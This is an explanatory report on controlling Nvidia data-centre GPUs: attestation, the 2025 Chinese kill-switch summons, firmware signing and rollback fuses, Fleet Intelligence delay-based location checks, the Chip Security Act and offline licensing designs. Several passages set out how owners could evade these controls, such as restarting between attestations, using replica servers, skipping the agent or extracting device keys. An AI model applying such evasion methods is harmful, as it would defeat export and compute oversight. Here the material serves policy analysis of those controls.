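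The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia before publication. They found no way to read the main body of a customer's data, but the exposed details could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. They attribute the gaps to older code that Nvidia has to adapt to stricter requirements piece by piece. A use limit added to the same firmware would probably run into the same difficulty.

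Much of the design remained hidden from the researchers, who could not follow how the GSP starts SEC2 or explain why SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. When a customer asked on Nvidia's forum how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines work together, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names and "we do not document these further."

### The operator as attacker and the owner as attacker

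Confidential computing is meant to protect against the machine's operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the attacks that Nvidia tries to prevent, including malicious software, a return to older software, the replay of recorded messages and basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables a hardware debugging port and restricts the remote-management connection to general information about the card's health.

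Nvidia's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The operator of a GPU can always cut its power or disconnect it from the network. A hospital using that GPU would lose access to it, but the hospital's records would stay secret.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt the data in its own memory or the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. It says that the later B100 encrypts both, but that no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode for testing at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell systems.

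For a use limit, the owner is the attacker, and the excluded attacks become much more important.

If a regulator asks a company for a new attestation report every day and the company ignores the request, nothing in the documented H100 design stops the chip from working. The owner can also turn off confidential computing and run ordinary programs. A law could let the regulator penalize companies that fail to report.

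Physical attacks are also more practical for an owner than for a data thief. A thief wants the data in one particular GPU and may destroy that data by opening the chip. Gu and colleagues point out that modern packaging makes permanent damage likely. An owner with 10,000 GPUs can destroy some of them while developing a method, and can work in a private laboratory with plenty of time. An owner that extracted a device key might be able to produce false reports for that GPU. Since each chip has a different key, the owner would have to repeat the attack for every GPU it wanted to impersonate, and a regulator might notice the same identity in two places.

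Enforcement also depends on who decides whether a GPU has passed attestation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates pass. Gu and colleagues instead describe the driver and the GPU agreeing on keys during start-up, with the verifier in the customer's virtual machine checking the report later. A hospital has good reason to run that verifier honestly, but a company that trains models on its own GPUs is both customer and operator, and it could run a verifier that approves everything. The regulator would have to run its own verifier elsewhere, and the GPU would need a way to confirm that the regulator had approved it.

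Confidential computing can make oversight harder. If a government asked a cloud provider to watch for large training runs, a tenant using confidential mode would hide its program and data from the provider.

Owners whom a limit might target already have this hardware. Nvidia's release notes give minimum firmware versions for confidential computing on the H800 and H20, two chips it designed for China to comply with US export rules.

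### What an attestation report proves about use

| Question | Answer from the GPU's report |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes, through the device key and its certificate |
| Which firmware is it running? | Yes, for the components that the GPU measures |
| Is confidential computing on? | Yes |
| Where is it? | Not directly, although Nvidia also uses attestation in a service that checks location |
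| Is it training a model or running a finished one? | No |
| How much has it computed? | No |

The CPU can provide some of the missing information by signing a measurement of the software that the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch, which a remote verifier can check together with the GPU's report. If the virtual machine contained only an approved program for running one finished model, the two reports would be good evidence of its purpose. But a typical virtual machine can download and run new programs after launch, and its launch measurement would be the same whether the customer then trained a model or simulated the weather.

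The GPUs' attestation reports cannot show how large a job is. A Blackwell server can assign up to eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, so a training run on 10,000 GPUs would involve at least 1,250 virtual machines. The reports could look the same if each virtual machine belonged to a different customer running a small job.

A report also describes the GPU only at the time of the check. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, once the firmware loads, nobody can modify it until the next reset, and a reset destroys the session keys. A verifier that kept an encrypted connection open would therefore detect a restart. If the verifier checked only once a day, the owner could restart the GPU with confidential computing off, train a model for 23 hours and restart it in the approved mode before the next check. The second report could be as valid as the first, because none of the contents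 Gu and colleagues describe record what the GPU did in between.

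## The 2025 dispute over kill switches

The owner of an H100 can ignore a failed attestation check and keep computing. In July 2025 the Chinese government asked Nvidia about a much stronger form of control, the ability to track a chip and use a kill switch on it. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner shut down a chip remotely. Nvidia denied that its GPUs have one.

### The summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, the Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's normal security controls. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

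The claim may come from Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published that May. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. But the article described preventing an unlicensed chip from starting as a harder problem. Foster planned a bill that would direct US regulators to write rules for this, and he still wanted to ask manufacturers how they would implement it. If this article was the regulator's source, the regulator's notice described remote shutdown as a finished technology when it was only a proposal.

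The summons was a mild measure. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The regulator had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of Nvidia, which would have been more serious. The US memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some Chinese companies had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains.

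The US government had lifted its ban on H20 sales only about two weeks earlier, Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

### Reber's case against kill switches, and the replies

On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia also published the post in Chinese on WeChat, according to Jiahui Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don't Have Back Doors*, but in much of it Reber argues against American policymakers who want built-in controls.

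Reber mainly objects that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. An attacker who gained control of it could disable many machines, and Reber points out that Nvidia GPUs are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. He prefers several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut a system down.

Foster (2025) had offered a partial answer before Reber wrote. Foster wants chips that stop unless their owners renew a licence, and in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* he suggested splitting the key that signs the licences among six countries, any four of which could issue one. A thief would then need the keys of four countries to forge a licence, and two countries could drop out without blocking renewals. But every chip would still run the same checking code, so a flaw in it would affect all of them. Nvidia would also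 remain a single point of failure if it alone signed the firmware, because it could sign a version that ignored the licences.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave government agencies a way to decrypt them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* recounts that a 1994 research paper found a weakness in how the chip authenticated this access. The authentication relied on a 16-bit hash, which has only 65,536 possible values. Users could therefore find a false match by trial and error and send encrypted messages that the government could not read. The government ended the project in 1996.

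The weakness found in the Clipper chip in 1994 let the chip's own users bypass the control built into it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit how an unwilling owner uses a chip. Reber instead presents the Clipper chip as a warning about outsiders who exploit a backdoor.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks on exported chips, rejects the comparison in *The Chip Security Act*. It argues that the Clipper chip was a secret programme that required new hardware and exposed the content of messages, whereas a location check could be openly documented software that reveals only roughly where a chip is. The group also opposes kill switches and claims that the bill it supports forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch.

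The two sides disagree most about consent. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The CAIS Action Fund says that owners would also control its location software. This meets Reber's condition, but a smuggler could turn the software off, and the authorities would have to notice that the reports had stopped. Foster's licences would instead require a start-up check that the owner cannot bypass, because owners could refuse a control that needed their agreement.

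Reber also warns that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. The summons is evidence for this, because Chinese officials were already citing tracking functions that US lawmakers had only proposed. Supporters of controls expect a commercial benefit. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the United States could allow more exports if it knew where the chips were. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, also argues that security features on chips could reduce national security risks while protecting users' privacy.

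### What evidence the two sides offered

CPO Magazine found no public evidence for the Chinese accusation. The most detailed public version came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways in which someone could build a kill switch into an H20:

- a circuit in the power-management module that cuts the power after, for example, 500 hours of use
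- start-up firmware that checks the chip's location or authorisation and refuses to start it, or slows it down
- a driver update, installed to get new CUDA features, that carries an instruction to activate a backdoor

These are designs, and the article does not report finding any of them in an H20. Its example of a 500-hour limit is implausible for chips then in use, because a chip that runs continuously reaches 500 hours in about three weeks. The H20 had been selling well since 2024, so customers would have noticed such a limit. A longer limit, or one triggered by a signal, would be harder to rule out.

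A signal would also have to reach the chip. Readers commenting under Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, asked how a remote command could reach a GPU that sits inside a computer and does not handle its network traffic. One of them, Clive Robinson, described a reverse arrangement where the chip works only while it receives encrypted "stay alive" messages, but he thought users would easily notice it. An H20 that ran for months on an isolated network would be good evidence that the chip does not need such messages.

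Nvidia's public evidence was not much better. Reber's post is a categorical denial without test results, source code or an outside audit. People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Such proof would be hard to provide because outsiders cannot read GSP-RM's source code, and even a complete copy would not show whether the circuits match their documentation.

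In mid-August Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices with some high-end chips to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, took this as a sign that China's security services had been "onto something". The report shows that the worry about tracking was reasonable, but the trackers were added by officials, are not a function of Nvidia's firmware, and can't turn a GPU off.

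### What came of the inquiry

On 22 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had answered the Chinese government and hoped the response would be "sufficient" (Kurtenbach, 2025, *'It's up to, of course, the United States government'*). He did not report a verdict from the regulator, and it remains unclear how the inquiry ended.

Chinese authorities had meanwhile begun to discourage purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices sent to a range of companies, which warned most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work. Fortune (2025) noted that Beijing would also welcome companies buying Chinese chips. Yuyuan Tantian's article also complained that the H20 was outdated and used too much energy, and Schneider and Zhang suggest that some ministries wanted lower prices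 or an advantage in trade talks. The security concern may still be sincere, but because there were other reasons to discourage purchases, the warnings are weak evidence about what is in the chip.

Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in China a year later. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, these sales came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter of Nvidia's 2026 reporting. In November 2026 the company said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

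### Signing firmware and delivering it

If the US government ordered Nvidia to disable the H20s already in China, Nvidia could write and sign a version of GSP-RM that prevents the GPU from starting. It could be confident that the chips would accept the signature, but it would then have to get the file onto machines it does not own.

The host driver supplies GSP-RM from the computer's own storage at each start, because the GPU does not keep it when the power goes off. The file normally comes in a driver package that the machine's administrator has chosen to install, so an administrator can keep the old firmware by not updating the package. None of the documented start-up steps on Ampere or Hopper involves communication with Nvidia, so a machine without an internet connection can keep starting this way for as long as the hardware lasts.

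The VBIOS and the FSP's replaceable firmware are stored on the card, so a change to them would remain even if the old driver were reinstalled. Someone would still have to run the update on the machine, though an administrator could do so without knowing everything it contained.

| Action against a GPU already sold | What Nvidia can do alone | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Add a limit to the firmware | Write and sign the new version | Someone must install it on the machine |
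| Block a return to older firmware | Design the new version to raise the chip's minimum version | The chip must run the new version or another authorised update |
| Withdraw approval of the chip | Revoke its attestation certificate | Others must refuse to use the chip, which still works |
| Withhold support | Stop supplying drivers and fixes | The owner must come to need them |
| Send an immediate stop command | Nothing that Nvidia's public documents describe | The chip must already contain a way to receive and obey the command |

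Many owners make delivery easy by installing driver updates automatically, and they would probably run the new GSP-RM before anyone had examined it. Reber writes that Nvidia's software tools work with the user's "knowledge and consent", but an administrator who agrees to an update cannot read the closed firmware inside it. The administrator of an important cluster would be more careful and might first test the update on one server. The test would reveal firmware that stops the GPU at once, but not firmware that waits six months to do so.

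### What rollback protection can and cannot do

An owner who discovers the limit will want the old firmware back, and rollback protection can close this route. In the usual form of the scheme, each firmware version has a security number, v, the chip's fuses hold a minimum number, f, and the chip accepts signed firmware only if

v ≥ f

Suppose the fuses hold the number 4 and Nvidia introduces a limit in version 5. An owner who tries version 5 can still go back to version 4, because 4 is not below the number in the fuses. But if version 5 burns another fuse while it runs, that number becomes 5 and the chip will never run version 4 again. The owner then has no earlier version to fall back on if version 5 turns out to be faulty, which is a reason for a manufacturer to burn fuses sparingly.

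Rollback protection can keep an owner from going back to older firmware, but it cannot make the owner install newer firmware. A chip burns the fuse that blocks earlier versions only if it runs version 5.

On Ampere, the fuse check described in the Linux documentation applies to Booter, the program that verifies GSP-RM. Nvidia could probably block an old GSP-RM by revoking the Booter that accepts it and supplying a new one that doesn't. Foster considers rollback protection necessary for his licences. He also complains that Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on whether GPUs have a debug mode that bypasses secure boot. If such a mode worked on chips already sold, their owners could avoid the fuse check.

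### The pressure to update

Nvidia can make old firmware inconvenient without blocking it. Its driver requires a matching version of GSP-RM, so an owner who needs a new driver has to take the new firmware too. The owner might need the new driver for a CUDA feature, a security fix or newer GPUs that the old driver does not support. Yuyuan Tantian's point about CUDA is fair in this respect, since an owner who depends on Nvidia's software has to keep accepting code from Nvidia.

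This pressure takes effect slowly. A laboratory that trains models with its own software on 10,000 H20s can leave its system unchanged, and the chips will be as fast next year as they are today. The laboratory will lose access to newer programs and keep known security flaws, though these matter less on an isolated network. A cloud provider has less freedom, because its customers expect current software and may reject a GPU whose firmware fails attestation.

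### What is documented for data-centre GPUs

Public documents are clear about signature checks and certificate revocation on Hopper and Blackwell but vague about rollback protection. Nvidia warns against returning Hopper servers to older firmware, but it is unclear from the warning whether the hardware would block the older version.

The documents discussed here do not specify when Nvidia burns the version fuses, whether an ordinary driver update can burn them, or whether the owner is warned first. They also do not describe a remote stop command. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a company would be unlikely to document a secret one.

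### A kill switch and the authority to sign one

Reber's denial concerns the chips as they are now. It may well be true, and the Chinese government produced no public evidence against it. But a Chinese buyer also has to consider what firmware Nvidia might sign in the future, perhaps under orders from the US government. Britain made a similar demand of Apple, according to CPO Magazine, when it secretly told the company to create a backdoor into its encrypted cloud storage. Apple withdrew the encryption feature in Britain instead of complying.

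Nvidia's signing authority is therefore a legitimate security concern even if no kill switch exists. But it is much less useful than a kill switch to a government that wants to stop chips already abroad, because the owners would have to install the code that disables them. A data centre that disconnects its H20s and keeps its present drivers is safe from whatever Nvidia signs later. It would still be exposed to a trigger hidden in the chip or the firmware it already runs, and its operators have little evidence except Nvidia's word that no such trigger exists.

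## Location checks through Fleet Intelligence

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about technology for tracking chips. That December, Nvidia disclosed optional software that could estimate a GPU's location. A year later, it was making the software, called Fleet Intelligence, a condition of business for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence can help show where a GPU is, but it cannot slow the GPU down or switch it off.

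### The software and the GPUs it covers

US export rules bar sales of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

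According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell and was looking for ways to support Hopper and Ampere. Wccftech reported that the software would show which country a chip was operating in.

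Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. NVIDIA describes how it works:

1. The operator of a data centre installs a small program, the agent, on each server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.
2. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It cannot change the server's configuration.
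3. On GPUs that support it, the agent also requests a signed attestation report. Nvidia's attestation service checks the report, either daily or on demand.
4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, which can group servers by site.

The service covers data-centre GPUs from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It does not cover Ampere GPUs. It supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, even though the H100, a Hopper GPU, can produce attestation reports for confidential computing. Fleet Intelligence therefore has no signed proof of which chip is reporting on a Hopper GPU.

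Nvidia's account of the released service does not mention network delay or explain how Nvidia confirms that a server is at the site shown on the dashboard. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which cites The Register, lists network delay among the data the service collects and signs. Nvidia has probably kept the delay check it described in 2025, but the public evidence for this is second-hand.

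### How a delay limits the distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message and receives the reply t milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance twice, so the GPU can be no further away than

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

A round trip of 10 ms puts the GPU within 1,000 km.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a GPU in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The reply would take at least 3 ms, but indirect cable routes and network equipment add delays, so the server might measure 10 ms. That would rule out Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 ms. Grunewald, a researcher, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The measurement would not show whether the GPU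 was in Malaysia, in Singapore or on Sumatra.

The server cannot separate the delay caused by distance from other delays. If the GPU in Kuala Lumpur takes 20 ms to prepare its reply, the total rises to 30 ms and the limit to 3,000 km, which includes Guangzhou in southern China. The server could safely subtract the 20 ms only if the owner cannot make the GPU answer faster. An owner who cut the preparation time to 5 ms could use the 15 ms saved to hide another 1,500 km of distance.

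Repeating the measurement helps because congestion varies, and the shortest delay gives the tightest limit on the GPU's distance from the server. Using several servers also helps, since the GPU must be within the distance limit for each one.

An owner can easily add delay, which makes the GPU seem further away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, carrying signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that a GPU with a 10 ms round trip could be up to 1,500 km away.

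A short delay is strong evidence that a GPU is nearby, but a long one may only reflect a busy network. The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 ms to rule out that the GPU is in China, and signing the reply could alone take longer than that.

Satellite positioning is more precise than the delay method, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early research paper on that method, argues that delays are harder to falsify and precise enough to enforce export controls. According to Transformer, satellite signals are also too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

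### Why the GPU has to sign the reply

The delay indicates only the distance to the machine that responded. A smuggler could send a GPU to Shanghai and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in its place.

To prevent this, the server can send a random number and require the GPU to sign it, as in attestation. The computer in Kuala Lumpur doesn't have the GPU's private key, so it would have to forward the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which would add more than 35 ms. If the smuggler had extracted the key from the GPU, the computer could sign the number itself, which would defeat the check.

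Nvidia or a regulator also needs to know which GPUs each customer bought. Otherwise a customer could use a GPU that is in Malaysia to pass the check for one that is not. With such a list, a customer that bought 1,000 GPUs would have to produce 1,000 different signatures, and a replica server could not produce the signature of a missing GPU. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case in which this would have been useful. US prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted servers worth about $510 million to China within a few weeks in 2025 and used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

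The check's reliability also depends on who measures the delay. If Nvidia's server times the reply, the owner cannot shorten the result. If the agent times it, the owner can modify the agent to report a false number, and the GPU's signature would then prove only that nobody had changed the number after the GPU signed it. Nvidia has not published enough detail to establish which method it uses.

### From an option to a condition of business

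When Nvidia disclosed the software in December 2025, it told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but Nvidia declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the technology journalist Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to control smuggling because operators could choose not to install it.

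Nvidia began to remove that choice in autumn 2026. Exame reported on 6 November, citing Bloomberg, that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. It was unclear whether the rule would also apply to existing partners.

Pressure on Nvidia then increased quickly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The US government was investigating Megaspeed over alleged chip smuggling, according to Infobae, and the company said it had complied with export law. Huang returned eleven days later. New US rules on remote access took effect on 19 November, while he was away. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to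 any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies barred from buying those chips.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI. Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

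Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of those in use, since Nvidia's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands. Most of the operators joined voluntarily, which a smuggler would be unlikely to do. The figure shows that the software works at scale with willing customers, but not that it catches diverted chips.

Much about the requirement is still unclear:

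- Nvidia has not said when it starts, which generations it covers or what happens to providers that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).
- TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no published penalties or enforcement procedures.
- TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how audits will verify a location.
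- TechPowerUp applies the requirement to any non-US provider that rents out Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* applies it to "some" overseas providers.

The obvious penalty for a provider that refuses would be to stop selling it chips, and Nvidia has a precedent for this. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

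Nvidia could use its control over future sales to make the optional location checks mandatory, without new hardware. It also had more reason to do so than a year earlier. The remote-access rules gave it a direct interest in knowing where its customers' GPUs were and who was using them, and Congress was considering a legal requirement for location checks. In early October, Nvidia was still dismissing the diversion of chips as insignificant, according to Infobae. At the December hearing, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reported.

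### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: inspections of data centres, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals, or "pings", from the chips. A location check therefore need not involve the chip's firmware. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose among the methods.

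Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main deadlines from that version:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year after the Act becomes law; 180 days in the original bill |
| Commerce issues a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | One year after the Act becomes law; 180 days in the original bill |
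| Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | Two years after the Act becomes law; one year in the original bill |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after the study |

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace machines beforehand. The objection is sound, and the alleged use of replica servers suggests that the risk is real.

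The duty to report failed checks could matter more than the choice of mechanism. A chip that stopped responding would have to be reported to BIS, even if nobody knew where it was, once the company responsible had been given reasonable time to repair the fault. The duty also covers evidence of tampering.

The Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause in the bill against requiring kill switches or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area.

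The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence authorisation bill. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act. Congress had not yet published the bill's text or voted on it, but Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

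### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, the congressman and former chip designer, gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

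Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical. But his account is plausible because Nvidia had already released Fleet Intelligence, which collects location data from customers' GPUs, and is marketing it to cloud companies.

The association's objection is stronger if it means that the checks may not work against owners who tamper with them. Nvidia has shown that it can monitor the GPUs of customers who cooperate, but it has not published a test in which someone tried to fool the location check.

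Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen examined these limits in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They judged methods by whether a regulator could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and whether it could be repeated. They favoured a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and considered this more reliable than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to post chips to an inspector. Pings would also cost less than relying on inspections as the number of chips grows.

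They cautiously support location checks. They expect a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and think the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Transformer, by contrast, cites research by Grunewald's colleagues suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. The estimates may be compatible, because someone also has to run the servers, keep records and send inspectors.

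CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence does not meet this standard, because Nvidia sells the chips, runs the service that receives the data and decides whether the attestation reports are valid. A finding that a large customer had diverted its GPUs could reduce Nvidia's sales and damage its credibility.

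### What a smuggler can escape

| What the owner does | What Fleet Intelligence could show |
|---|---|
| Never installs the agent | Nothing |
| Removes the agent, then ships the GPU to China | The time of the last report |
| Ships a Blackwell GPU to China and leaves the agent running | A longer delay, provided that Nvidia measures it reliably |
| Replaces a Blackwell server with a replica | No valid signatures from the missing GPUs |
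| Keeps the GPU in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company | The correct location, but not who is using it |

A smuggler can avoid the location checks by never installing the Fleet Intelligence agent, because the GPU starts and runs programs without it. A data centre with no internet connection could not send the reports even if its owner wanted to.

A GPU's failure to report is useful information only if someone knows that it should be reporting. If Nvidia knows that it supplied 1,000 GPUs to a neocloud and only 900 report, it can ask about the other 100. They may be broken, in storage or still in their boxes, so an inspector would have to check. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a record for exported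 chips but, as Rehman points out, would not require it to.

Changes of ownership are a large part of the problem. Huang told the Senate committee that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent example in which Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Missing reports could have prompted an inspection if that customer had been a neocloud required to enrol every GPU, but Nvidia's new requirement might not have applied to a reseller or a shell company.

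The threat of losing future supplies works best on an established cloud company that needs the next generation of GPUs, but a shell company set up for one large purchase can close as soon as it has shipped the chips.

A company in China can avoid the location check without smuggling by renting a GPU in Malaysia and using it over the internet. Nvidia has begun to ask its cloud customers for assurances about remote users, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It has also warned them to keep Chinese clients to no more than 49%, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. These measures depend on cloud companies knowing their clients and reporting them honestly.

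Even a successful location check only starts an investigation. Officials may be able to prosecute the seller and stop the next shipment, but the GPUs already in Shanghai will keep running. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate.

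## Proposals for chips that stop without a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, which is delivered without a permanent network connection. If the authorities stopped renewing the licence of a GPU in Shanghai, it would eventually stop working, even if they did not know it was there and sent it no command. Nvidia's virtual-GPU licences work similarly, but part of the licence check runs on a CPU that the customer controls.

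Two published designs would put the whole licence check inside the chip. One is firmware that might run on GPUs already in use, and the other is a set of circuits that manufacturers would have to build into new ones.

### A licence check in firmware

The idea comes from two reports published in January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by the think tank CNAS (2024). In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) designed the simplest version he could, so that a manufacturer could deliver it quickly as an update. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months to develop and a more robust version six. He thought the work was probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware would not have to recognise what a program was doing.

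The design relies on three security features. The chip must verify its firmware's signature, or the owner could delete the licence check. It must have rollback protection, or the owner could reinstall an older version without the check. It must also record which licences it has used, in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite.

A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself and the amount of use it allows. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces a chip's circuits, and his example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use that up in

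10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds

or about 7.7 days. A licence for 30 days at that speed would need to allow about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

The check works as follows:

1. The chip completes its secure boot and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It confirms that the identity number is its own, that the allowance makes sense (a negative number would not) and that the signature is the regulator's. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who replaced the key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.
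3. It confirms that the licence's number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, then records the new number.
4. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter falls as the clock runs.
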